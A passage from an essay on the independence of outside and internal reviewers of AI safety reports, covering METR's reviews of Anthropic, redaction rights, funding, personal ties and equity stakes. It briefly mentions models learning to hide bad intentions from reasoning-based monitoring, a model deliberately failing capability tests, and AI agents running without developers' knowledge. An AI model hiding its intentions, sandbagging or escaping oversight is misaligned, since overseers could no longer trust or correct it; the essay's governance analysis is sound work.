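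A useful review should reduce the number of objections, but so would pressure on the reviewer. Someone who sees only the final version can't tell which objections Anthropic resolved and which METR dropped to be agreeable. By March 2026, METR had started publishing two reviews, one of the report as first received and one of a revised version, and recommending the first to readers. This makes it much easier to see what Anthropic changed and whether METR softened its criticism.

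METR's questions also led to a correction. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic relied partly on that reasoning to detect bad intentions. If training had rewarded or punished the content of this reasoning, the models might have learned to hide such intentions. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR deserves credit for asking, but the correction also depended on Anthropic's willingness to investigate, and the same question would have achieved little at a company without it.

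To rely less on the company's word, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's official answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact staff in private, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check because that person might not know about a problem or might not want to contradict an employer.

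Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, but made no changes. METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would use this right to prevent leaks of confidential information, not to approve conclusions about safety. Anthropic seems to have kept to this, though an informal understanding would have given METR little protection in a serious dispute.

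### Criticising the argument and accepting the conclusion

METR gave its harshest published verdict in May 2026, on the part of a later risk report that covered models automating research and development. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low, partly because of flaws in Anthropic's staff survey. METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

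The reasoning is sensible, but METR had the advantage of reviewing the model late. By May the model had been in public use for months, so METR could no longer affect the original decision to release it. A reviewer with the same report but no later evidence would have had to either reject Anthropic's conclusion or accept it on weak grounds.

METR's reviews of October 2025 and March 2026 both criticised parts of the argument but accepted the conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said publicly in an August report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2".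 METR calculated from the private version of that report that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

These criticisms are evidence of independence. A reviewer that wanted above all to please Anthropic would not have published that the company's report failed to support its conclusion, or that the company might have missed its own warning threshold. But a company can tolerate criticism of its argument much more easily than a published finding that its model is too dangerous to use. A reviewer might therefore be willing to criticise the argument but not to reject the conclusion.

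Four agreements don't show that METR would be unwilling to disagree. With the invented approval rates from the earlier examples, four approvals would lower the chance that a reviewer is independent from 50% to only about 38%. Even that exaggerates the effect, because the four reviews concerned similar models from one company. The risk was probably low each time, in which case a reviewer with nothing at stake would also have agreed. A harder test would be a case where the evidence was finely balanced and the company was waiting to release the model. METR could make its future verdicts more informative by publishing in advance what evidence would lead it to reject a conclusion.

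### Who controls the text

METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which assessed the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without their developers' knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

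The companies still had other kinds of control. Each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the project without this being disclosed. If companies with alarming results were more likely to leave, the report would make the industry look safer than it was without readers knowing.

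METR says that its need for good working relationships with companies influenced the project's design, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A reviewer who didn't need good relationships with the companies might also leave out such a claim. But METR's admission is direct evidence that access can influence a reviewer that takes no fee, even if METR stands by its conclusions.

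The terms have varied since then. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in a shorter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The next month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on much deeper access. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers.

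| Subject of the review | Power over the text | Effect on the published version |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic could review it before publication | No changes |
| AI agents at four companies, May 2026 | Each company could redact its own information or leave silently | Lost some supporting details |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic could review and edit it | METR signed off on the final text |
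| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto or redact it | Minor wording changes and a better method |
| Speed of AI research, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Lost most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic changed little when it had a veto but removed a great deal when it could only redact, probably because METR had seen far more confidential material by November. Deeper access improves the reviewer's judgement but can leave the public with less of the reasoning to check. Even an unused veto can do harm, because reviewers who know about it may write more cautiously from the start.

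The new access followed a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place outside evaluators inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it decides which material falls into them.

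Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR had earlier explained, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. Gyges is right that METR's authority depends on Anthropic. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but those examiners have legal authority. METR's main protection is that Anthropic announced the arrangement publicly, so ending it after a damaging review would attract attention.

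METR may also become easier to replace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the research group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as other evaluators and mentions early talks with several more organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Several reviewers could catch each other's mistakes if they examined the same models and published separately. If Anthropic gave each job to only one of them, it could favour whichever reviewer caused it the least trouble.

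### Should the reviewed company pay?

One argument for letting companies pay is that good reviews are expensive. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's ability to recruit, especially given how much AI companies pay. A reviewer that takes no fee but has too few experts can miss a serious fault, just as a compromised one can. Gujarat's cheap audits show how reviews suffer when no one will pay what a good one costs. It also seems fair that the company that creates a danger and profits from it should pay to have it checked, rather than a charity or taxpayers.

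Reviewers funded by donations can still be influenced. A donor who is very worried about AI might be more likely to renew a grant after an alarming review, which would push reviewers toward harsher verdicts. Companies also sometimes have reason to want a strict reviewer. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. They suggest that reputation should matter more in markets with few auditors, but add that even very concentrated American markets have not kept reporting reliable without a regulator.

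A company that pays its reviewer directly can reward a favourable verdict without asking for one. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, provide some evidence of this outside Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

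Most of this case is against letting the company choose its reviewers and set the terms of their pay, not against company funding itself. AI companies could pay a fixed levy into a pool that a separate body uses to appoint and pay reviewers. If the levy didn't depend on the verdict, the company would have no financial leverage over the reviewer. The Gujarat trial supports this only indirectly, because its pool came from money raised for the study, not from the factories. The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call these figures tentative.

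Assigning reviewers at random would be harder for AI because few organisations can do the work and a new reviewer needs time to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings like this. This would save time but also give reviewers and staff longer to become friends.

A pool would also leave the company in control of access. A reviewer with guaranteed funding still can't examine an unreleased model unless the company agrees or a law requires it. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including their funding, access and independence. The most valuable part of such a proposal would be a right of access that a company couldn't withdraw after a bad review.

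## Personal ties with the authors

A personal tie can soften a reviewer's verdict even if nobody would punish an objection and the reviewer owns no shares in the company, because the reviewer values the tie for its own sake. A guaranteed right of access would protect reviewers from losing a client, but an objection could still end a friendship.

### From family to professional circle

The ties that matter in safety review range roughly from family, romantic partners and housemates, through friends and former colleagues, to members of the same small professional circle. People in such a circle go to the same conferences, comment on each other's drafts and share many acquaintances, but may never have met outside work.

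This order is only a guide, since a reviewer may care less about an estranged brother than about someone who sat at the next desk for five years. The closest ties are the rarest, because a researcher might have one partner and two housemates but know a hundred people in the field. These close ties are also the easiest to prove, as a marriage certificate or a shared address documents them. Friendship leaves no such record, and two people can sincerely disagree about whether they are friends. Anthropic's ban on family, romantic and household ties for outside reviewers therefore covers the relationships that are easiest to check.

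Some personal ties also give a reviewer a financial stake in the company. If a reviewer's wife works there and holds equity, a harsh verdict could upset her and make the couple poorer.

### How a tie changes a verdict

Most people dislike hurting someone they know. A reviewer who watched a friend give up weekends to finish a safety assessment can imagine how the friend will feel when told that the assessment proves very little. This reluctance mainly affects what the reviewer reports, so it should weaken if the reviewer can comment anonymously, although in a small team the author may recognise the reviewer's writing style.

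Reviewers may also expect favours in return for a lenient review. The author might review their work next year, recommend them for a job or invite them to join a project. Neither has to propose a bargain if both expect to deal with each other again. This motive is closer to self-interest than affection, so it can arise even between people who don't much like each other.

A reviewer who has always found an author careful may trust the summary and skip half the test results. If reading all the results would reveal a fault 80% of the time, reading a random half might reveal it only 40% of the time. Such trust is dependence only if the reviewer is partly protecting the relationship, for example because asking for the raw results would seem insulting.

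People with similar training often share assumptions that neither side questions. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, quotes a grant reviewer who thought that applicants working on anything other than neurotoxicology weren't doing interesting science. A neurotoxicologist applying to this reviewer would have benefited even if the two had never met. Shared assumptions don't depend on friendship, so promising that a friendship would survive the review would not remove them. They often accompany personal ties, though they are not strictly a form of dependence, and they can make several reviewers miss the same fault.

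### What a reviewer learns from knowing the authors

Personal ties with the authors can make a reviewer more lenient, but also better informed. Suppose the authors report in a safety assessment that they read a sample of the model's conversations and found nothing worrying. A reviewer who doesn't know them can't tell whether they read 2,000 conversations closely or skimmed 50. A former colleague may know which they would normally do, which of them tends to be overconfident, and whom to ask about what was actually done.

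In the earlier example, an approval from an independent reviewer, here a stranger to the authors, had a likelihood ratio of 4.5. A reviewer who knows the authors might approve 97% of safe systems and 15% of unsafe ones, for a ratio of about 6.5, because the reviewer's extra knowledge improves the review more than kindness toward the authors weakens it. If a kinder reviewer approved 98% of safe systems and 25% of unsafe ones, the ratio would be about 3.9, and the stranger's approval would be better evidence. Finding out which case is more common would require data.

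### Separating expertise from bias at the NIH

The economist Danielle Li measured the effects of reviewers' expertise and bias on grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concludes that reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The detailed figures below come from the 2013 draft, which describes the method at length.

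The draft covers 93,558 applications for the NIH's main research grant between 1992 and 2005. On average, about 30 scientists attended each committee meeting, and they voted anonymously. Li counted a reviewer as connected to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. The NIH already barred co-authors, colleagues, advisers and advisees from discussing or voting on an application, so the study mostly concerns the loosest kind of tie, belonging to the same professional circle.

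Good scientists attract more citations, so comparing connected and unconnected applicants would confuse merit with favouritism. Li instead compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers at a meeting, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve for four years and do most of the initial scoring, while temporary members are similar scientists with less influence. An applicant cited by two permanent members should therefore be about as good, on average, as one cited by two temporary members, and Li's checks supported this. If the applicants cited by permanent members win more often, the likely reason is those reviewers' influence.

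Li also needed to know how good the rejected proposals were. Applicants for this grant often submit nearly completed research, which they can publish even if the NIH rejects the proposal. Li therefore took papers on the proposal's topic published within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted their eventual citations.

With these measures, a simplified version of Li's equation is:

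P(funded) = a + bQ + cT + d(Q × T)

Q is the quality of the proposal, and T is 1 if the applicant has an influential connected reviewer and 0 otherwise. Bias appears in c, because it raises a connected applicant's chances by the same amount whatever the quality of the proposal. Expertise appears in d, because a better informed committee responds more strongly to quality. If c is positive and d is zero, the reviewer favors the applicant but doesn't help the committee judge the proposal.

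Li found that reviewers' connections to applicants both biased committees and helped them judge quality. The average chance of funding was 21.4%. For a given number of connected reviewers, having one more who was a permanent committee member raised that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Bias accounted for about 0.5 of those points, the same benefit as improving the proposal by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees were also more than 50% more responsive to quality when a permanent member had cited the applicant, so weak applicants could be worse off with a reviewer who knew their subject well.

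Connections affected funding decisions more than they affected scores. Li takes this as a sign that reviewers are more likely to act on their bias when it could decide the outcome. Safety reviewers may do the same in borderline cases.

Li calculated which proposals the committees would have funded if they had treated connected applicants like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and connected applicants would have won 4.5% fewer grants. NIH-funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer publications and citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), which covers the published version of Li's study, puts the loss in quality from excluding closely linked reviewers at around 3%.

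Li's result is the best evidence that excluding everyone who knows the field can backfire, but the margin is small. Citations also come from the same community as the reviewers. If a whole field overrates a topic, it will fund and cite too much work on it, and some of the bias will look like good judgement. The NIH had already excluded the closest professional ties, so the result is not evidence for letting people review their friends.

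A mistaken grant wastes some money, whereas a mistaken safety approval could kill people. These higher stakes make both bias and ignorance more harmful, so they aren't enough reason to give up expertise for less bias. A reviewer who doesn't know the authors can also approve an unsafe system, by not knowing where to look.

### Reviewers who favour a colleague's associates

Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, studied closer ties than Li did. After a court ruled in their favour, they obtained the scores of 114 applicants for 20 fellowships that the Swedish Medical Research Council offered in 1995. Five reviewers rated each applicant. The council recorded any affiliation between an applicant and a committee member, and that member could not score the application.

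Wennerås and Wold compared applicants of the same sex with similar publication records. They measured those records mainly by adding up the impact factors of the journals that had published each applicant's papers (a journal's impact factor is roughly how often other papers cite one of its articles in a year). The average applicant had a total of 40 points. Applicants affiliated with a committee member scored 0.22 points higher for competence, on a scale from 0 to 4. An applicant without an affiliation needed 67 more impact points than an affiliated one to get the same score, equivalent to about three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*.

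The affiliated committee member did not vote, so the extra marks came from the other members. Wennerås and Wold suggest that these members raised their own scores to compensate for their colleague's absence. If so, excluding the conflicted reviewer did not remove the reviewer's influence, because the remaining members had a tie to their colleague. An AI company could have the same problem if it excuses an author's close friend from a review but leaves the review to the friend's team.

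The size of the bonus is very uncertain. Only about 14 of the applicants had an affiliation, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 29 to 105 impact points. The affiliated applicants may also have been better in ways that a list of journals doesn't capture, for example because they had trained in stronger laboratories.

In 2008, Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the analysis with newer applications to the Swedish council and found that an affiliation with a reviewer raised scores by about 15%. They acknowledged in *Correction to: Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (Sandström and Hällsten, 2020) that they had misinterpreted the interaction effects, which describe how one factor changes the influence of another, and so overestimated gender inequality. The 15% figure also deserves some caution because it comes from the same regression. Both the original analysis and the repeat found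 favouritism towards affiliated applicants, but both covered medical research in Sweden.

Other evidence suggests that intellectual closeness can make reviewers harsher. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016), by Stephen Gallo and colleagues, cites an experiment with blinded review in which reviewers were tougher on applications closer to their expertise. Krisch reports in *Tough Crowd* that Gallo's own results also suggest the harshest critiques often come from the people who know the field best. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues likewise argue that scores depend systematically on how far a proposal is from the evaluator's knowledge.

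Reviewers in the blinded experiment couldn't favour their friends because they didn't know whose work they were reading, so the experiment probably shows the effect of knowledge without much loyalty. Knowing a subject can make reviewers stricter, because they also know its usual weak points. But it doesn't always do so, since Li's reviewers were better informed and still favoured their own areas. Nobody can say in advance which way a shared specialism will push a particular reviewer.

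### Auditors and directors

Auditors, like safety reviewers, judge someone else's account of a company. In *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*, Guan, Su and colleagues (2016) studied auditors in China who had attended the same university as their client's executives. These auditors were more likely to give a favourable opinion, especially if the client was in financial distress. Their clients' accounts also contained more discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that managers can use to change reported profits.

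Guan and colleagues found that clients with connected auditors were more likely to have to revise their earnings downward later. If these auditors had given favourable opinions because they knew from university which executives were honest, their clients' accounts should have held up better than other companies' accounts. Outsiders seldom get such a clear test of a safety assessment, because a system with a 2% chance of causing a disaster will usually cause none, whether or not the reviewer was right to approve it.

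Ties to the board members who oversee a company's accounts could in principle help an auditor. *Do Social Ties between External Auditors and Audit Committee Members Affect Audit Quality?*, a study by He, Rui and colleagues, describes how such a tie could give an auditor better information and support against managers who want to leave an error uncorrected. Similarly, a safety reviewer with a friend on the board might find it easier to stand up to an executive. But Donghui Wu, who worked on both studies, says in CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing* that trust based on social ties makes collusion easier and ends up harming audit quality.

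Company directors have to judge a chief executive whom they may have known for years. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, examined Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. Directors are usually considered independent if they have no financial or family ties to the chief executive or the company. Hwang and Kim also checked whether the director and chief executive shared a university, military service, home region, academic discipline or industry. They counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two shared at least two of these, or one plus a connection through a third person.

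By the usual definition, 87% of the boards had an independent majority, but only 62% did when Hwang and Kim also required social independence. Boards that met the usual definition paid their chief executives about as much as other boards did. Those that were also socially independent paid $3.3 million a year less, when average pay was $12.8 million. They were also more likely than boards that met only the usual definition to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance.

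These are correlations, and a complicated company might need both a highly paid chief executive and a board that works well with them. Hwang and Kim reply that the extra pay was followed by worse performance, which this explanation doesn't predict. Their measure of personal ties misses real friendships and counts some people who share a background but have never got on. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

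*External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (2011) reports that investors reacted worse to a company's merger bids if its independent directors had many ties to the chief executive. Such companies were also worth less, particularly when shareholders had weak rights. The directors may not have deliberately put the chief executive first, as they might have failed to gather enough information or consider the alternatives properly. But other research links friendly boards to more innovation, especially in firms that need a lot of advice. The studies of pay and dismissal are probably a better guide to safety reviews, which depend on someone being willing to say no rather than on the free exchange of information that advice requires.

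### A small field

AI safety research is a small field, and people move between companies and the organisations that review them. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team that Leopold Aschenbrenner belonged to, announced in 2024 that he was joining Anthropic. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Such moves make it likely that a reviewer will eventually have to judge a former colleague's work. These people made their moves public, though, and changing jobs is not evidence that anyone has gone easy on a former colleague.

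In a field this small, it is hard to find a reviewer who has no close ties to a report's authors. Suppose 1,000 people are qualified to review a risk report, each has close ties to 50 others, and 20 people wrote the report. If ties were random, a reviewer would have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of having no close tie to any author. In a field of 20,000 people with the same number of ties each, the chance would be about 95%. Real ties also cluster by subject, so the people who best understand a report's methods are the most likely to know its authors.

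The field would also lose a lot of knowledge if it relied only on reviewers who don't know the authors. METR asked whether training had rewarded the content of the models' reasoning, which led Anthropic to correct its report. A capable engineer from another industry might not have thought to ask that. Li's results suggest that the benefit of such knowledge can outweigh the bias that comes with belonging to the same circle. But they don't support review by an author's partner, who may know little more about the system than other specialists do.

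Shared assumptions may be the harder problem, because everyone in the field reads the same papers and uses many of the same tests. If the authors and all the available reviewers believe that a model can't deliberately fail a test of its abilities, nobody will check whether it did. Adding a second reviewer from the same field won't help much, even if they have never met the authors. A specialist from another field, such as fraud investigation or aircraft safety, could be more useful, despite needing help with the technical details.

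Reviewers also form ties during the work. The six METR employees in Anthropic's offices will see evidence that outsiders can't, and they will eat lunch with the people who produced it. A check for conflicts of interest on their first day would miss friendships they made over the following year. Some may come to care more about these people's good opinion than they would about owning Anthropic shares.

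Readers can't see most of these relationships, and guessing who is friends with whom would be unreliable and unfair. They can instead use the career histories people publish and whatever reviewers choose to disclose. A review could state how many of the authors each reviewer has worked with, and for how long, without revealing anything about anyone's private life.

### A housemate, a student and a rival

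Suppose a reviewer shared a flat with one of the authors for two years and moved out three years ago. They may still be close friends or may have fallen out, and this matters more than the fact that they once lived together. Living with someone shows whether they are kind and pay their bills on time, but it is a poor guide to how carefully they analyse test results. A former housemate who is still a friend therefore has much of the bias of a close tie but little useful knowledge of the author's work, and is a worse choice than a former colleague who is equally fond of the author.

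A professor who reviews a former student's work knows far more than an outside reviewer about how the student works. But the professor may also feel proud of the student, may have recommended them for the job, and probably taught them the methods under review. If those methods have a flaw, the professor is less likely than other reviewers to notice it. The professor's knowledge may also be out of date, because someone who was careful as a student may rush as an employee. The professor could still tell another reviewer where the student's work tends to be weak, and leave the verdict to someone else. If the professor does object, readers should take the objection very seriously.

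A reviewer who dislikes a rival author has the opposite bias. The reviewer doesn't value this relationship, but the counterfactual test still applies, because the pleasure of seeing the author fail is a consequence of the verdict. Li considered that reviewers might see applicants in their own area as competitors, but found that they favoured such applicants on balance.

Suppose the rival approves only 70% of safe systems and 8% of unsafe ones. The rival's approval then has a likelihood ratio of 8.75, almost twice that of the independent reviewer's approval in the earlier example. The rival's objections are weaker evidence, because they are only about three times as likely if the system is unsafe as if it is safe, compared with eight times for the independent reviewer's. But a rival will search hard for faults and has no reason to spare the author's feelings. A company could ask the rival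 for a list of specific problems and have someone else judge how serious they are. If a problem is an error in a calculation, the rival's dislike doesn't matter, because anyone can redo the calculation.

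## Stock, options and the company's valuation

A safety reviewer who owns part of the company may lose money by objecting, even if the reviewer can't be dismissed and has never met the people whose work is under review. AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, so many internal reviewers have this financial stake. The value of their equity changes with the company's valuation, without anyone deciding to reward or punish them.

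### Shares, options and vesting

A share is a small part of a company's ownership. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, called the strike price, which a company usually sets at the share's value on the day it grants the option. If the share price rises above the strike price, the option is "in the money", and the employee can buy a share for less than it is worth. Employees don't use an option when the share price is below the strike price, because they would lose money.

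Employees usually earn equity gradually, or "vest" it, over several years. Under a common American arrangement, a grant vests over four years, with nothing vesting until the end of the first. An employee who leaves after two years keeps half the grant and loses the rest. Reviewers with unvested equity therefore lose more money if they are dismissed, which adds to the pressure not to displease the company. Vested equity is normally theirs to keep even if they do displease it, so it only gives them a financial stake in the company's value.

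Staff of a listed company can sell vested shares on most trading days, but staff of a private company usually have to wait for a tender offer. The company arranges this sale at a set price and often limits who can sell or how much. A private company also has no daily share price, and its valuation comes mainly from what investors paid in the last funding round. A damaging review may therefore not reduce the recorded value of staff's shares until the next round.

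Suppose a reviewer holds 20,000 vested options to buy shares at $40 each, and the shares are worth $50. Exercising the options now would yield $10 a share, or $200,000. If a critical review lowers the share price by 10%, to $45, the options would yield only $100,000. A colleague with $200,000 of shares would lose $20,000.

If the share price is S and the strike price is K, a small percentage fall in the share price reduces the profit from exercising by S/(S − K) times that percentage. In the example the multiplier is 50/10, or 5. For an early employee with a strike price of $5 it is only about 1.1, so very old options behave almost like shares. The formula exaggerates the loss for someone who can wait. An option with years left to run is worth more than its immediate profit because the share price may rise in the meantime, so a 10% fall would reduce its value by less than the 50% the formula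 gives.

Options can also make a risky release attractive. Suppose that releasing a doubtful system would move the share price from $50 to either $70 or $30, with equal probability. The average is still $50, so a shareholder gains nothing on average. The reviewer's options, which yield $200,000 at a share price of $50, would yield either $600,000 or nothing, an average of $300,000.

### What an objection costs a shareholder

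A reviewer with equity can estimate the expected personal cost of a critical verdict:

expected cost = value of holding × fall in value × P(verdict is decisive)

A reviewer's expected cost of objecting to a release is the value of their shares, multiplied by the fraction of that value they would lose if the release were blocked and by the chance that the loss would happen only because of their objection. Suppose a reviewer owns $2 million of shares, blocking a release would lower the shares' value by 10%, and an objection has a one in five chance of blocking it. The expected cost is $40,000, compared with $24,000 for the risks of losing the job and missing a promotion in the earlier example of a reviewer who feared dismissal.

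If the company's leaders would quietly overrule an objection anyway, raising it costs a reviewer who owns shares almost nothing. Equity therefore discourages objections most when they would change the outcome. A reviewer who has objected freely to minor points may still find it hard to object to the release itself.

Equity can also give reviewers a reason for caution, because a disaster would lower the share price. Suppose the system, if released, has a 5% chance of causing an accident that halves the company's value. The reviewer's average loss is then 2.5% of their holding, or $50,000. An objection with a one in five chance of preventing the release saves an average of $10,000, which reduces the net cost of objecting from $40,000 to $30,000. The reviewer still has a financial reason to approve. Shareholders also bear only the harm that the company ends up paying for, and a serious AI accident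 could do far more damage to other people than to the company's valuation.

### Influence without a threat

Equity can sway a reviewer's verdict without anyone threatening the reviewer. If an unfavorable verdict makes investors expect smaller profits, they lower the share price and the reviewer's own holdings lose value, though the investors may never learn the reviewer's name.

Anonymity protects a reviewer from an angry manager, but it doesn't remove the influence of equity. An objection that stops a release lowers the value of the reviewer's shares by the same amount whether or not it is signed. Comparing named and anonymous comments on the same draft could therefore reveal fear of dismissal but would miss the effect of equity.

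A financial stake can influence a reviewer without the reviewer noticing. Someone who knows that a tender offer is coming in March may read an ambiguous test result in February slightly more favorably, and would honestly deny having thought about money. Colleagues' holdings can also influence a reviewer who owns no equity. If twenty friends at the company each own $2 million of shares, a 10% fall in the share price costs them $4 million in total, so the reviewer may hesitate, for their sake, to report a problem.

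### What staff at OpenAI and Anthropic hold

Employee stock holdings at the leading AI companies are large. Reuters reported in October 2025 that current and former OpenAI employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. According to The Wall Street Journal that December, OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A 10% fall in the share price would reduce the value of one year's stock at that average by $150,000. But the average is a poor guide to any one reviewer's holdings, since grants vary with seniority and people who joined early may own many times as much.

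Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $350 billion in February 2026, before counting the new money they put in. An employee's shares nearly doubled in value on paper in about five months. At that rate, a reviewer's financial stake can change greatly between risk reports, even if the reviewer receives no new shares.

Anthropic has let some of its staff sell shares, but many of those eligible seem to have spent the proceeds on exercising more options, partly for tax reasons, which kept their money in the company. By November 2026 Anthropic was heading for a stock market listing, according to The Next Web. A listing would make it easier for staff to sell, usually after a waiting period of several months. It would also give the company a public share price, so reviewers could watch the market react within minutes to bad news about their company's models.

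### Stock options and whistleblowing

In the company valuation experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, advisers were paid only a few dollars, and the method of payment had no clear effect on their private estimates. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined larger stakes, in the form of options granted to ordinary employees at companies whose shareholders had sued them for false accounting. False accounting usually exaggerates a company's performance and raises its share price, so employees with options profit as long as nobody exposes it.

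The study covered 784 lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. According to Posner's (2016) summary, these companies granted ordinary staff options on an average of 2.49% of their shares during the alleged misreporting, compared with 1.62% at companies in the comparison group. The accused companies had granted 2.17% before the misreporting began and granted 1.67% after it became public.

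Companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted options over 1.37% of their shares during the misreporting, compared with 2.44% where nobody did. Employees' accumulated options covered 3.47% of shares at companies with a whistleblower and 6.14% at those without one. Rajgopal attributes the difference to companies in effect paying their staff not to speak up.

The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. The accused companies were already granting more options than the comparison group before the misreporting began, and that earlier difference accounts for nearly two thirds of the later gap. Companies that pay generously in options are often young and growing fast, and their staff may differ from other companies' staff in loyalty or knowledge of the accounts. Call and colleagues describe their evidence as circumstantial, since they couldn't observe why any employee stayed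 silent. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agrees and finds the results puzzling in several respects.

Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) found in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* that when companies increased ordinary employees' option pay, they did more to manage their reported earnings, mainly through business decisions rather than accounting adjustments. A company might, for example, postpone research spending to make a quarter look better. The link was weaker at companies under closer monitoring. This is somewhat reassuring about equity in general, but less so about equity held by internal reviewers, who are supposed to do the monitoring.

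More valuable options did not always make people less willing to report fraud in an experiment by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson. In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, they asked 211 participants how likely they would be to report a fraud, and varied whether the participants' options were close to vesting and whether they were in the money. When vesting was close, participants were more willing to report if the options were in the money than if they were not. When vesting was far off, they were most willing to report if the options were out of the money.

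Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people with valuable options about to vest want to stop a fraud before it damages the company. They also offer a less flattering explanation, that these people plan to sell their stock first and so have much less to lose by reporting afterwards. Half of the participants who held stock options in real life said they would sell their stock if they discovered a fraud and had the chance, which would be illegal insider trading. These are stated intentions about an imaginary fraud, so they are weak evidence of what people would do, but they suggest that the timing of sales matters. A reviewer at a private company can't sell on the day they find a problem, and may be tempted to wait until after the next tender offer to raise it.

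### Directors and rating agencies

The accounting evidence above concerns employees who might report a fraud, whereas a reviewer has to make a judgement. *Are Independent Audit-Committee Members Objective?* (Magilke, Mayhew and Pike, 2009) tested judgement more directly. A company's audit committee is the part of its board that oversees its accounts and appoints its auditor. American rules forbid auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, but many people consider it good practice for audit committee members to own shares in their company, so that their interests match those of other shareholders.

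Magilke and colleagues ran a laboratory market in which some people playing committee members received no stock-like pay, some received pay tied to the wealth of current shareholders, and others received pay tied to the wealth of future shareholders. A flattering report helps current shareholders sell at a higher price, while a gloomy one helps future shareholders buy more cheaply.

Members without stock-like pay were the most objective. The others favoured whichever shareholders, current or future, their pay was tied to. General optimism about the company can't explain this, because the bias changed direction with the pay. Timing therefore also matters for safety reviewers. A reviewer about to sell shares gains from good news now, whereas one about to receive new options gains from a low share price on the day the company sets the strike price.

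Reviewers at the credit rating agency Moody's became more exposed to a share price in October 2000, when Moody's split from the business information company Dun & Bradstreet and became a separate listed company. Its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), remained a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the listing. This removes the effect of changes that affected both agencies equally, such as a recession.

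According to the study's 2013 draft, Moody's rated 5,722 new corporate bonds from 1995 to 1999 an average of 0.302 notches lower than S&P did, a notch being one step on the rating scale. From 2001 to 2005, it rated 2,783 new bonds an average of 0.286 notches higher than S&P did. This shift of 0.588 notches came from Moody's, since S&P's own ratings didn't change.

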